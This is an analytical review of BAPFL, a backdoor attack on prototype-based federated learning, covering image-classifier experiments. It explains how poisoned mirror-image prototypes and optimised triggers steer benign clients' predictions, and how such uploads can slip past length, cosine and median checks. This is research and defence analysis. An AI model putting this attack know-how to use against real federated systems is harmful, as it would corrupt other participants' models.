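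| Dataset | 10% of clients | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62.2 (+23.6) | 69.4 (+27.0) | 71.5 (+21.6) | 75.6 (+19.2) |
| FEMNIST | 60.3 (+48.5) | 69.7 (+51.8) | 72.7 (+51.6) | 73.6 (+31.9) |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.6 (+35.4) | 47.9 (+37.2) | 49.9 (+36.5) | 50.7 (+37.1) |

At an attack rate of 10%, attack success rises from 38.5% to 62.2% on MNIST, from 11.7% to 60.3% on FEMNIST and from 10.3% to 45.6% on CIFAR-10. These gains are much larger than the irregularities in the baseline rows, and they appear in all twelve settings. The higher CIFAR-10 rates are also far above the roughly 9% expected from random guessing among a client's five labels. Main-task accuracy changes by less than two points in every setting except CIFAR-10 with six attackers, where it drops from 65.7% to 61.9%.

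This is the best evidence in the paper that manipulated prototypes can affect other clients' predictions. Attackers in FedProto have no other channel to the benign clients, so if the two arms use the same triggers and differ only in the uploads, the uploads must have caused the gain. However, the table gives only averages over ten runs, and an average of 45.6% could combine runs with strong backdoors and runs with none. Lian and colleagues found that several of their attacks, which used shared weights, succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so they reported how many runs showed each effect in the same direction.

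The effect of adding attackers is harder to reconcile with the theory. In the calculation above, the sideways shift in one round is proportional to the attackers' share of the weight, so going from two attackers to eight should roughly quadruple the shift. Yet success on CIFAR-10 rises only from 45.6% to 50.7%. With shared model weights, Lian and colleagues found that going from one attacker to fourteen raised success on CIFAR-10 by 48.7 points, measured when the attackers stopped.

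One possible reason is that two attackers are already enough. If benign clients follow the global prototypes closely, small shifts accumulate, and over 200 rounds two attackers may move the prototypes about as far as eight would. A larger share of attackers would then mainly move them there sooner. Measuring the global prototypes at each attack rate would show whether they end up in similar places.

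Missing classes don't explain the plateau at 50.7% either. Clients that have never trained on the target class rarely predict it, but the full attack still reaches 77.4% on CIFAR-10 with two attackers.

Poisoned uploads might make benign models easier to fool simply by disturbing the prototypes, largely regardless of the direction of the shift. The three flips can't rule this out, since they all move the prototype sideways in the same direction and by the same amount. A control could have the attackers upload vectors just as far from the global prototype but in random directions. A success rate near DBA's own would support the account behind Theorem 1, while a rise as large as with the mirror would mean the theorem isn't needed to explain the increase.

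As further evidence for their account, Zeng and colleagues repeat their plot of one benign FEMNIST client under DBA, this time with poisoned prototypes added. The trigger prototypes now separate from the clean prototypes of their original classes, and more of them approach the global prototype of the target label. The separation from the original classes is consistent with their theory, but the plot again covers only one client.

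The plot also raises the question of why the triggered images move towards the target label in particular. The prototype uploaded for class 2 steers benign clients' embeddings of 2s away from part of the embedding space. It may contain some information about 7, because an attacker whose network places triggered 2s near the 7s will push the prototype for 2 away from 7. That would keep the two classes far apart and might explain why clean accuracy holds up, but it wouldn't train a benign feature extractor to embed a triggered 2 as a 7.

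The trigger is a more likely source of that direction. Describing the plot for DBA alone, Zeng and colleagues write that its trigger prototypes "are optimized toward the global prototype of the target label". If this means that the DBA attackers also trained their triggers, the triggers may already have pushed images towards the target class, but too weakly to change most labels. The poisoned prototypes would then only have had to reduce the influence of the original class.

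## How a moved prototype reaches a client's predictions

Suppose the attackers have moved the global prototype for class 2. The shift affects the next prediction of a client that uses the nearest-prototype rule, but it can change a private classifier's predictions only after further training.

### A direct effect under the nearest-prototype rule

The nearest-prototype rule puts the border between two classes halfway between their prototypes. If one prototype moves along the line that joins them, the border moves half as far. With the prototype for 2 at 0 and the prototype for 7 at 4, the border is at 2. Moving the first prototype to −1 moves the border to 1.5, and a triggered 2 with an embedding of 1.8 becomes a 7. The client doesn't have to retrain anything for this to happen. It only has to download the new prototypes. (This example and the calculations that follow are illustrations, not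 published results.)

A clean 2 at 1.8 would also become a 7, so this kind of shift lowers main-task accuracy. A sideways shift is more selective. Suppose the embeddings have a second coordinate, with the prototype for 2 at $(0,0)$, the prototype for 7 at $(4,0)$, and a triggered 2 at $(1.8, 2)$. The triggered 2's squared distances from the two prototypes are 7.24 and 8.84, so the rule labels it 2. If the attackers move the prototype for 2 down to $(0,-0.5)$, its squared distance from the triggered 2 grows to 9.49 and the label changes to 7. A clean 2 at $(1.8, 0)$ keeps its label, because its squared distances are now 3.49 and 4.84.

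In general, moving a prototype by a vector $\delta$ changes its squared distance from an embedding by

$$|\delta|^2 - 2\,\delta\cdot t$$

where $t$ is the embedding's offset from the old prototype. The offsets of clean samples average out to zero, so for them the average change is only $|\delta|^2$, which is tiny for a small shift. Triggered samples all have offsets in roughly the same direction. If the attackers move the prototype the opposite way, the second term adds to the distance of every one of them. This gives the mirror image in BAPFL a plausible way to work without much loss of accuracy.

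But in this example, the label changes mostly because of the trigger, which moves the image almost halfway to the 7s. The shift adds only the remaining distance needed. If the attackers move the prototype for 7 down by the same amount, the label goes back to 2.

The direct effect also requires clients to compare embeddings with the server's prototypes rather than their own. Clients in Tan and colleagues' system probably do this, because the algorithm ends each round by updating every client's set with the global prototypes, although the printed prediction formula omits the bar that marks prototypes as global. In *Prototype Helps Federated Learning* (Qiao, Park and colleagues, 2023), the server explicitly sends the aggregated prototypes to clients for use in prediction. In a system like that, poisoning the last exchange before deployment could be enough to change predictions.

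### The longer route through a private classifier

Downloading a poisoned prototype does not change the labels a client predicts with its private classifier. The prototype affects those predictions through training, when the embeddings of the client's clean 2s move towards the prototype's new position and the classifier adjusts to them. The training data contains no triggered images, so training doesn't teach the network to connect the trigger with the target label.

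The outcome then depends on whether triggered images move along with the clean ones. In the single-coordinate example, clean 2s lie around 0, 7s around 4 and a triggered 2 at 1.8. Training moves the clean 2s to −1, and the classifier's border settles near 1.5. If the triggered image stays at 1.8, the classifier labels it a 7. If it moves by the same amount as the clean 2s, it ends up at 0.8 and remains a 2, now 0.7 from the border instead of 0.2.

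A triggered 2 is mostly an ordinary picture of a 2, so its embedding should probably move at least part of the way with those of clean 2s. It might not if the trigger covers or overwhelms the features that training adjusts. In Zeng and colleagues' plot of one FEMNIST client, trigger prototypes separate from clean ones, which suggests that the embeddings of some triggered images don't move with the clean ones.

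The same issue arises under the nearest-prototype rule, but later. In the first round after a shift, the extractor hasn't yet changed, so every triggered image keeps the same embedding. As training continues, the embeddings of triggered images may follow those of clean images and undo part of the direct effect. An attack could therefore look stronger just after a shift than many rounds later.

Sideways shifts are much less effective against a private classifier. In the two-coordinate example, 2s and 7s differ only in the first coordinate, so a classifier trained on them gains little from using the second. If its border is at 2 on the first coordinate, it labels the triggered image at $(1.8, 2)$ a 2 however far the server moves its prototypes up or down. Once the clean 2s have followed the poisoned prototype down, the classes also differ slightly in the second coordinate, and the classifier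 may begin to use it. This indirect effect is weaker and slower than the direct one.

The private classifier is still not a reliable defence, because clean data constrains the border only where there are clean embeddings. If all the 2s lie below 0.5 and all the 7s above 3.5, every border between those values is correct on the training data, and the label of an image at 1.8 depends on where training puts the border. Poisoned prototypes can move the border within this gap without any triggered examples. But the attacker can't see the client's classifier, so it has little control over which way the border moves.

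### How a small minority gains weight over many rounds

The poisoned shifts add up over the rounds if benign clients follow the global prototypes. A simple model shows by how much. (It is a simplification for illustration and doesn't come from the literature.)

Let $b$ be the position of a class's benign prototype when nobody attacks, the same for every benign client. Under attack, the benign prototype $p$ settles between $b$ and the global prototype $\bar P$:

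$$p = (1-r)\,b + r\,\bar P$$

The number $r$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely clients follow the server. We can derive this form by assuming that the classification loss rises by $\frac{\kappa}{2}\|p-b\|^2$ as the prototype moves away from $b$, where $\kappa$ is a constant, and that the alignment term is $\lambda\|p-\bar P\|^2$. Their sum is smallest at $r = 2\lambda/(\kappa+2\lambda)$, so $r$ grows with $\lambda$.

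Attackers with a share $m$ of the weight upload the same point $q$ in every round, and the server averages:

$$\bar P = (1-m)\,p + m\,q$$

Substituting the first equation into the second and solving for $\bar P$ gives the point at which the system comes to rest. There, $q$ has the weight

$$w = \frac{m}{1-(1-m)\,r}$$

in the global prototype and $r\,w$ in each benign one. The rest of the weight is on $b$.

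| How closely clients follow ($r$) | Global prototype, 10% attackers | Benign prototypes, 10% | Global prototype, 40% attackers | Benign prototypes, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When attackers hold 10% of the weight and $r = 0.5$, their point $q$ gets a weight of only 0.09 in the benign prototypes. At $r = 0.9$ it gets 0.47, almost as much as the benign clients' data. At $r = 1$ the benign prototypes move all the way to $q$, however few attackers there are, because the data no longer pulls them back.

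The prototypes' remaining distance to the resting point is multiplied by $(1-m)r$ each round. For $m = 0.1$ and $r = 0.9$ this factor is 0.81, so they cover 99% of the way in about 22 rounds. Real clients would need longer, because the model assumes that each one settles completely within a round, while those in the BAPFL experiments make only one pass over their data in that time. Even so, 200 rounds should usually be enough.

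The model requires a squared alignment term. Tan and colleagues use one in their convergence proof, and OpenFGL, a software library with its own implementation of FedProto, also uses one. OpenFGL averages the squared error over the entries of the embedding, so for embeddings of 50 numbers, the same $\lambda$ gives a fiftieth of the pull it would give with the full squared distance. Values of $\lambda$ from different implementations are therefore not directly comparable.

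Zeng and colleagues use the unsquared distance, so the pull has the same strength however small the gap is. A benign prototype moves all the way to the global one if that lies within $\lambda/\kappa$ of $b$, and otherwise moves $\lambda/\kappa$ towards it. Once the prototypes stop moving, the benign ones have moved by $\lambda/\kappa$ or by the full distance to $q$, whichever is smaller. The attackers' share $m$ no longer affects this distance, only how fast the prototypes reach it and where the global prototype ends up.

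That would fit the puzzling CIFAR-10 results, in which quadrupling the number of attackers raised the success of the distributed attack with poisoned prototypes by only about five points. But in the BAPFL experiments the pull acts on individual samples, which scatter around their class mean. When the gap is small compared with the scatter, the pulls on different samples partly cancel, and the net effect is close to that of a squared term. The actual effect is therefore probably somewhere between the two versions.

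The model also treats the attackers' upload as a fixed point, whereas BAPFL's attackers recompute the mirror image from the latest global prototype. If the trigger prototype stays put, each new mirror image lies farther from it than the last, so the real drift is larger than the model predicts. The model also uses the same $r$ in every direction, although $r$ probably varies. If the server moves all classes together, clients can follow easily, because their classifiers only need the classes to stay apart. They will much more strongly resist a shift that pushes the 2s into the 7s. The weights in the table describe where prototypes end up, and a large weight need not mean many changed labels.

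### Raising the alignment weight

If BAPFL works by shifting benign prototypes, stronger alignment should make it more effective. Zeng and colleagues ran the full attack on MNIST with the alignment weight $\lambda$ set to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Attack success stayed high, with only minor fluctuations. Main-task accuracy was also mostly stable, but fell at high attack rates. With 40% of clients compromised, it dropped from about 97% at $\lambda = 1$ to 92% at $\lambda = 5$, so the error rate on clean images more than doubled.

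Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack works across different settings of $\lambda$, and add that an attacker can avoid the loss of accuracy by using fewer clients. But the result fits less well with their account of why the attack works. In the squared version of the model, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 5 multiplies $r/(1-r)$ by five. If $r$ starts at 0.5, it rises to 0.83, and the attackers' weight in the benign prototypes rises from 0.09 to 0.33 at an attack rate of 10% and from 0.29 to 0.67 at 40%. If the success rate were limited by the attackers' influence over the prototypes, a gain this large should noticeably raise it.

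One reading is that poisoned prototypes mainly damage benign models rather than direct triggered images to the target label. A stronger pull towards bad prototypes makes clean embeddings harder to classify, which lowers accuracy, but it doesn't send triggered images to the target label more often. This is plausible because the loss that compromised clients minimise, as printed, has two classification terms and no alignment term. If the experiments used it in that form, nothing kept the attackers' embedding space aligned with the other clients' during training. A mirror image computed in the attackers' space could then be close to an arbitrary disturbance in a benign client's space.

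Strong alignment can also reduce accuracy with no attacker present. In the FEMNIST runs of Tan and colleagues, accuracy fell by about as much as in the BAPFL experiment. But the datasets differ, and accuracy in the BAPFL experiment fell only at high attack rates. If strong alignment were the only cause, accuracy should have fallen at low attack rates too. The attackers probably caused at least part of the drop, but measuring how much would require a run on MNIST with large $\lambda$ and no attackers.

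Attack success may instead have stayed flat because it was already near its limit. At $\lambda = 1$ it was 87.1% with two attackers and 91.1% with eight. Some triggered images may be impossible to flip, perhaps because a client has no training data for the target label. If the limit was around 91%, the runs with eight attackers couldn't have improved, and those with two could have gained only about four points, which could be mistaken for a minor fluctuation. The flat success rate is therefore only weak evidence against steering.

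A better experiment would vary $\lambda$ where attack success has room to rise, for example with poisoned prototypes added to the distributed attack, which reached 62.2% on MNIST with two attackers. It should also include $\lambda = 0$, where the server has no influence on a client with a private classifier, so any attack success must come from the trigger itself. But under the nearest-prototype rule, the server's vectors would still decide the labels. Zeng and colleagues start at $\lambda = 1$, where the prototypes already have considerable influence, so their sweep can't distinguish these cases.

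### Which rule produced the published numbers

In their proofs, Zeng and colleagues assume that a well-trained model follows the nearest-prototype rule. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the private classifier obstructs ordinary backdoors, because under that rule the classifier plays no part in prediction.

The assumption's wording, "in a well-trained PFL model" (PFL is the paper's abbreviation for prototype-based federated learning), can be read more mildly to mean that clients do use their classifiers, which usually agree with the nearest prototype. That is reasonable for clean images and honest prototypes. However, the proofs apply the assumption to triggered images and a global prototype that the attackers have just moved, where the classifier and the nearest prototype are most likely to disagree. If they agreed even there, the classifier would again provide no protection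 against the attack.

It isn't clear which rule the experiments used. In describing their metrics, Zeng and colleagues say only that they tested the benign clients' models on the clients' own test data, and their paper links no code that would settle the matter. Some indirect evidence suggests they used the classifier. Weight sharing, the protocol they compare against, has no prototypes and so needs a classifier, and a like-for-like test would use classifiers for both protocols. They also argue that clients without the target class lack classifier parameters for it, which would be irrelevant if the classifiers didn't make the predictions.

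The success rates, however, seem to favor the nearest-prototype rule, which can return labels a client has not trained on. In all twelve settings, the distributed attack with poisoned prototypes exceeds the estimated limit of about 44% for clients that return only labels they have trained on. But Tan and colleagues describe new clients as downloading only the global prototypes of classes in their own data. If the clients in the BAPFL experiments did the same, the 44% limit would hold under both rules, and something else would have to explain the high rates, such as non-random class assignments or a test that left out images whose target label the client lacks.

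FedProto doesn't resolve the question because it doesn't specify which of the two rules produced its results. The client code in OpenFGL trains on the classifier's outputs and contains no nearest-prototype prediction, but a separate module handles evaluation. The code also has no connection to the BAPFL experiments.

The numbers mean quite different things depending on which rule produced them. If they come from the nearest-prototype rule, BAPFL has changed the predictions of clients that use the server's vectors to assign labels, and its results are little evidence about private classifiers. If they come from the classifiers, the effect of the poisoned prototypes has survived training on clean data, which is a much stronger result. If Zeng and colleagues saved the benign models and the final global prototypes, they could check this without any new training by scoring the same triggered images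 under both rules.

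## Optimised triggers and the question of what causes the success

In the other half of BAPFL, the attackers train the trigger pattern until their own networks give the target label to images that carry it, rather than using a fixed white square. The attack with poisoned prototypes succeeds far more often with these trained triggers than with the older distributed trigger. But a trained pattern can also fool a network that nobody has poisoned, and Zeng and colleagues report no run that uses their trained triggers without the poisoned prototypes.

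### A trained trigger for each target label

For each target label $y_t$, the attackers learn a pattern $\delta$ and a mask $M$, each the size of an image. The mask determines how much of the pattern shows at each pixel of the image $x$:

$$T(x) = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot\delta$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the image keeps its own pixel, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. To train the pattern and mask, Zeng and colleagues minimise

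$$\mathcal{L}_{trigger} = \mathcal{L}_S\big(g(f(T(x))),\,y_t\big) + \lambda_1\big\|f(T(x))-\bar P^{(y_t)}\big\|_2 + \lambda_2\|M\|_1 + \lambda_3\|\delta\|_2$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the attacker's own feature extractor and classifier. The classification loss $\mathcal{L}_S$ is small when the attacker's network gives triggered images the target label. The distance term pulls the embeddings of those images towards the global prototype of the target class. The two remaining terms penalise large masks and strong patterns, so that the trigger is hard to see.

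The weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. If the mask penalty is a plain sum over pixels, covering 100 of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image adds 1.0 to the loss. Raising the target label's probability from 1% to 10% lowers the classification loss by 2.3, so a patch of that size could easily lower the classification loss by more than it adds in penalty (calculated here from the published weights). Zeng and colleagues call the triggers stealthy but report no measurement of their size or visibility.

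The attackers want a trigger for every label that some benign client holds, because a client that has never trained on 7s is unlikely to predict 7. Zeng and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker may know the benign clients' label sets, citing two earlier works as precedent, one of which concerns vertical federated learning, a different setting. The assumption is fairly mild, because the server broadcasts a global prototype for every class that any client holds, and a compromised client can learn the combined label set from these. Knowing each client's own labels would let the attacker choose a target that a particular client can predict, but the experiments fix the target by the rule $9-y$.

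Theorem 2 in the paper's appendix explains why the triggers should work on other clients. After training, the embeddings of images with the trigger for 7 lie close to the global prototype for 7. Assuming that clients predict by the nearest prototype, a benign client that holds 7s therefore labels such an image a 7. Like the proof of Theorem 1, this argument treats the attacker's and the victim's networks as interchangeable, but a pattern that moves an image's embedding close to those of 7s in one network may not do so in another.

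The argument also doesn't depend on poisoned prototypes, so if it is correct, it holds even when every client uploads an honest prototype. An attacker could then take part in training as an ordinary client, download the global prototypes, and train its triggers in private. That would be an evasion attack, which is carried out at test time on finished models, and the attacker wouldn't have planted anything in them.

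### The full attack with two to eight attackers

In the main experiment, the attackers use trained triggers and mirror-image prototypes together. The table gives BAPFL's attack success rate and main-task accuracy in percent, with the accuracy under the two older attacks for comparison:

| Dataset | Measure | 10% of clients | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | BAPFL, attack success | 87.1 | 88.4 | 88.9 | 91.1 |
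| MNIST | BAPFL, accuracy | 98.0 | 97.9 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| MNIST | Model replacement, accuracy | 96.8 | 97.4 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| MNIST | DBA, accuracy | 97.6 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 98.1 |
| FEMNIST | BAPFL, attack success | 87.4 | 88.5 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| FEMNIST | BAPFL, accuracy | 91.9 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 89.2 |
| FEMNIST | Model replacement, accuracy | 91.0 | 91.3 | 90.2 | 88.3 |
| FEMNIST | DBA, accuracy | 89.8 | 91.2 | 89.8 | 89.4 |
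| CIFAR-10 | BAPFL, attack success | 77.4 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 82.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | BAPFL, accuracy | 62.4 | 61.5 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Model replacement, accuracy | 66.1 | 63.9 | 60.8 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | DBA, accuracy | 66.0 | 60.3 | 65.7 | 66.4 |

Zeng and colleagues summarise BAPFL's gain in attack success over the older attacks as 35% to 75%, meaning percentage points. The smallest gain is 34.7 points, over DBA on MNIST with eight attackers, and the largest is 75.7 points, over DBA on FEMNIST with two. On CIFAR-10, where the older attacks barely exceeded the success rate that confused guessing might produce, BAPFL gains 64 to 68 points. Whatever the cause, benign clients' models give the attacker's label to most triggered images.

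The claim that accuracy stays comparable or improves holds for MNIST and FEMNIST. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is lower under BAPFL than under both older attacks with two and with eight attackers, by about 3.6 and 5.5 points. In the other two settings, it is lower than under one of them. Part of the gap may be noise, because the CIFAR-10 figures for the older attacks vary between 60% and 66% with no clear pattern. Zeng and colleagues don't report accuracy without an attacker, which would be the natural baseline for measuring how much the attack reduces accuracy.

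### Different mixtures of classes and samples

Zeng and colleagues also varied how the data are spread over the clients. They changed the average number of classes per client from 3 to 7 on MNIST and the number of samples per class from 40 to 120 on FEMNIST. On CIFAR-10, they raised the standard deviation of both numbers from 1 to 5. Attack success was at least 75% in every case.

In the MNIST test, a client that holds three random classes and returns only labels it has trained on can return the target $9-y$ for about 22% of its triggered images (by the same calculation that gave 44% for five classes). The 75% success rate is more than three times that. Zeng and colleagues describe BAPFL as working on clients whose labels include the target, so when counting successes they may well have left out images whose target label the client lacks. That would be reasonable if they treated the older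 attacks the same way, but they don't say whether they did.

In each of these tests, all clients use the same architecture, a small network with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers for MNIST and FEMNIST or three for CIFAR-10. A main reason to share prototypes is that clients can then use different architectures. Such differences would probably make it harder for a trigger trained on one client's network to work on another's.

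### Patterns that fool networks nobody has poisoned

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a network misclassify it. Attackers usually compute one for each image. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors on most images it is added to. It works without any tampering with the network's training, because it exploits features the network already responds to.

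Such patterns can carry over to networks other than the one they were made for. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), a pattern computed for the network VGG-19 fooled every other architecture tested on more than 53% of images from the ImageNet collection. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes good transfer between models as common. BAPFL's triggers are similar in that each is one pattern for many images. Under the rule $9-y$, the trigger for 7 only has to work on 2s, but its task is harder in another respect because it has to make the network output 7, while a universal perturbation succeeds with any wrong label.

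*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) tests targeted patterns, computing a separate one for each image on a substitute network. Against a classifier trained on clean data, the patterns succeeded 41% to 61% of the time when the substitute had a different architecture and 76% when it had the same one. Against a classifier trained with 1% poisoned data, they succeeded 82% to 97% of the time. The poisoning added 34 points on average, but an attacker with no access to the training data would already have had considerable success.

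A closer parallel comes from Zhang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *Concealing Backdoor Model Updates in Federated Learning by Trigger-Optimized Data Poisoning*. They designed an attack on weight sharing in which the malicious clients train a new trigger on the shared model in every round. To find out how much the trigger achieved alone, they made all clients honest, trained a trigger on the current shared model, and tested it on the model of the next round. With federated averaging, the final success rates were:

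| | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained trigger, all clients honest | 58.8% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| Trained trigger, 5% malicious clients | 97.7% | 99.7% | 100% |

More than half of the triggered images received the target label although nobody had poisoned the model. Under eight other aggregation rules, the trigger alone produced the target label for 18% to 78% of triggered images. Zhang, Gong and Reiter attribute this range to differences in how much the shared model changes between rounds, since a trigger works better when the next model resembles the one it was trained on.

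These attackers had an easier task than BAPFL's, because they had the victims' model and needed the trigger to survive only one more round of honest training. BAPFL's attackers never see a benign client's network. Researchers disagree about how well triggers transfer even when clients share weights. *A3FL* (2023), another backdoor attack, is designed around the observation that a trigger trained on one client's local model is much less effective on the shared one. Zhang, Gong and Reiter write that their own results don't support this.

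The best evidence against easy transfer between clients comes from Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They split CIFAR-10 unevenly over 40 clients, and each client used its own network to compute perturbed images that would fool the others. When the clients had trained alone, accuracy fell only from 38% on clean images to 33% on perturbed ones. It fell from 76% to 13% under FedEM, where clients train together but keep personalised models, and from 93% to 0% with one shared model. The clients' decision boundaries were also about three and a half times as far apart when they trained alone as under FedEM.

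FedProto clients fall between clients trained alone and FedEM clients, because they share no weights but their embeddings are roughly aligned. Alignment means the networks map a clean 7 to similar embeddings, but they may still respond differently to the same stray pixels. However, transfer between separately trained clients isn't always weak. On a two-class fake news recognition task, Kim and colleagues found that attacks between clients that had trained alone cut accuracy from 79% to 23%, though with large differences between clients.

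BAPFL's training procedure may also weaken transfer. The attackers alternate between training the trigger and training their network on triggered images. Once the network has learned to associate the pattern with 7, the trigger's classification loss is small, whether or not another network would take the pattern for a 7. A trigger trained on a clean network would have to rely on features that the network learned from ordinary images. *Bad-PFL* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an attack on personalised models, builds its triggers from natural features because any model trained on natural data already responds to them.

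### The combination Zeng and colleagues did not run

BAPFL changes both the triggers and the prototypes, so a full comparison needs four combinations. Zeng and colleagues report three. These are the success rates with two attackers, in percent, for MNIST, FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 in that order:

| | Ordinary prototypes | Mirror-image prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed trigger | 38.5 / 11.7 / 10.3 | 62.2 / 60.3 / 45.6 |
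| Trained triggers | no run | 87.1 / 87.4 / 77.4 |

The paper concludes that removing either component significantly reduces success, but it reports no run that removes the poisoned prototypes and keeps the trained triggers. The published results are compatible with that combination reaching either 80% or 40% success on MNIST, so the prototypes could add seven percentage points to the full attack or 47.

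The top row is the main evidence that poisoning matters, because switching to mirror-image prototypes raised success by 24 to 49 points with the distributed trigger. An effect that large probably wouldn't disappear completely with a better trigger, but it could shrink a lot. Suppose again that poisoned prototypes move the border between 2s and 7s from position 2 to position 1.5. An image of a 2 that a weak trigger moves to 1.8 is then labelled 7 only because of the poisoning, but if a strong trigger moves it to 3.5, it is labelled 7 with either border.

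The number of attackers offers some evidence for this. Going from two attackers to eight raises BAPFL's success by only 3.9 points on MNIST, 1.8 on FEMNIST and 4.6 on CIFAR-10. With the distributed trigger and the same kind of poisoned prototypes, the rise was about 13 points on both MNIST and FEMNIST. An attack that depends mainly on its trigger should respond weakly to the number of poisoned uploads, as BAPFL does. (So should an attack that is close to its maximum, or one for which two attackers are enough to move the prototypes over 200 rounds.)

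Even the small rise need not come from the prototypes, because adding attackers also gives the triggers more training. The compromised clients all download the same trigger network and train it further. Two attackers hold about 1,000 images between them, and eight hold about 4,000. Eight attackers also have more networks to train the triggers on. Kim and colleagues note that attackers outside federated learning combine several models because a pattern that fools several networks is more likely to fool another.

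The three ways to flip a prototype were all tested with trained triggers. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 their success rates mostly lie within six points of each other, which suggests that the exact upload isn't critical. But the ten-point gap on MNIST with two attackers shows that the uploads have some influence on the full attack.

Both halves probably contribute, and their proportions probably differ between datasets. On CIFAR-10, poor transfer between Kim and colleagues' separately trained clients makes it unlikely that triggers alone would reach 77%. On MNIST, where the images are simple and the distributed trigger already succeeded 38.5% of the time, a trained trigger might achieve most of the 87% on its own. This judgement is based on related experiments, and one direct test could overturn it.

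If the attack's success depends on poisoned prototypes, a server can stop it by detecting and removing them. If it depends on the triggers, the server can't do much, because a malicious client can upload honest prototypes and leave nothing to detect. The benign clients would then have to make their own networks less sensitive to such triggers, for example by training on perturbed images.

### Experiments that would separate the two causes

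In the simplest control, the attackers would train their triggers as before but send the server honest prototypes. Each attacker should compute its prototypes with a separate, clean network, because the network it trains on triggered images may have drifted. If the clients, data and random seeds are the same, the difference in success rate between this control and the full attack would be the contribution of the poisoned prototypes.

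A stricter test would have all 20 clients train honestly throughout. The experimenter would then take the data and networks of two of them, train triggers against the final global prototypes, and try the triggers on the other 18. This is close to what Zhang, Gong and Reiter did for shared weights. Any success would come from evasion alone. The test should also include a random pattern of the same size and strength, to show how often mere disruption produces the target label.

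Swapping triggers between runs would provide evidence that neither control can. In the full attack, triggers and poisoned models develop together. The experimenter could apply triggers from a poisoned run to clients from a clean run, and triggers trained in the clean run to clients from the poisoned one. If the triggers from the poisoned run worked about as well on clean clients as on poisoned ones, it would hardly matter whether the victims' models had been poisoned. If they worked only on poisoned clients, those models would have to contain something like a backdoor.

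Another useful test would repeat the clean run with clients that train alone and never receive a prototype. If a trigger succeeded on 30% of images for these isolated clients and 60% for honest clients that exchange prototypes, then sharing honest prototypes would have made the clients more alike and so easier to fool. An attacker could then benefit from the protocol without abusing it. All of these tests should measure the success rate on the same images with the same prediction rule, and results for individual runs should accompany the averages.

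These experiments would need little compute, since the published ones use small networks, 20 clients, about 500 training images per client and datasets with at most ten labels. But results at this scale would be weak evidence about larger systems. In a task with 1,000 classes, an attacker would need a trigger for every label it wants to target, and larger networks could make transfer easier or harder.

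Anyone who wants to experiment with BAPFL will probably have to rebuild it from its description. Zeng and colleagues posted the preprint in September 2025, and its public record lists no venue or code repository. The preprint has a 2026 AAAI copyright line, but that line comes with the conference's template and doesn't prove acceptance. No final conference version, official code or independent replication appears to be public. The code released under the nearly identical name *BapFL* (2024) is for a different attack, on shared feature extractors.

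## Defences that filter or reweight prototypes

To keep poisoned prototypes out of the average, a server can examine only the one short vector per class that each client sends. Published defences therefore look for vectors that differ from those the other clients send.

### Length, angle and distance to a median

The server can measure a vector's length, which exposes an attacker who scales up its vector. It can also compute the cosine similarity between the vector and a reference, such as the mean of all clients' prototypes for the class. This similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Alternatively, the server can take the median of each coordinate over all clients and measure the vector's distance from the result.

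The earlier example shows what these checks can catch. The global prototype is at $(10, 0)$ and the trigger prototype at $(8, 4)$. Suppose that most honest prototypes lie close to the global one, but that one honest client with unusual data has its prototype at $(9, 5)$. (This client and the other calculations in this section are illustrations, not published results.)

| Upload | Length | Cosine similarity to (10, 0) | Distance to (10, 0) |
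|---|---|---|---|
| Typical honest client, (10, 0) | 10.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unusual honest client, (9, 5) | 10.3 | 0.87 | 5.1 |
| Mirror image, (8, −4) | 8.9 | 0.89 | 4.5 |
| Origin flip, (−8, −4) | 8.9 | −0.89 | 18.4 |
| Global-prototype flip, (12, −4) | 12.6 | 0.95 | 4.5 |

A cosine check easily catches the origin flip, and a length check might catch the global-prototype flip. The mirror image, which BAPFL uses, looks less suspicious in both angle and distance than the unusual honest client's prototype. Its length is slightly more unusual than that prototype's, but the attacker can correct this by rescaling the vector.

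The server could also use the median as the global prototype, without deciding who is malicious. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes medians as more resistant to outliers than means, and as effective when every user's data come from the same distribution. That condition matters because a median limits the effect of large false values, but limits the effect of small ones only when honest clients agree closely. Suppose eight honest clients have the values −3, −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 in the second coordinate, and two attackers send −4. The mean moves from 0 to −0.8 and the median to −0.75, so the median hardly helps. If the attackers send −40, the mean moves to −8 while the median stays at −0.75. If the honest values are a tenth as large, the median moves by 0.075 even when the attackers send −4.

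### Honest clients that look suspicious

Clients often share prototypes because their data differ, so their prototypes rarely agree closely. One hospital may have an older scanner than the rest, and one group of people may write their sevens with a bar. A client with only a few samples of a class also has a noisy mean for that class. Different model architectures make the prototypes vary further.

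Detectors in other kinds of federated learning can also wrongly treat honest clients as untrusted, which *FedDLAD* (2025), a proposal for detecting backdoors, calls "benign exclusion". With prototypes, the excluded client still has to align with a global prototype that no longer reflects its data. If only two clients hold a class and their prototypes disagree, the server can't tell which one to exclude by comparing them.

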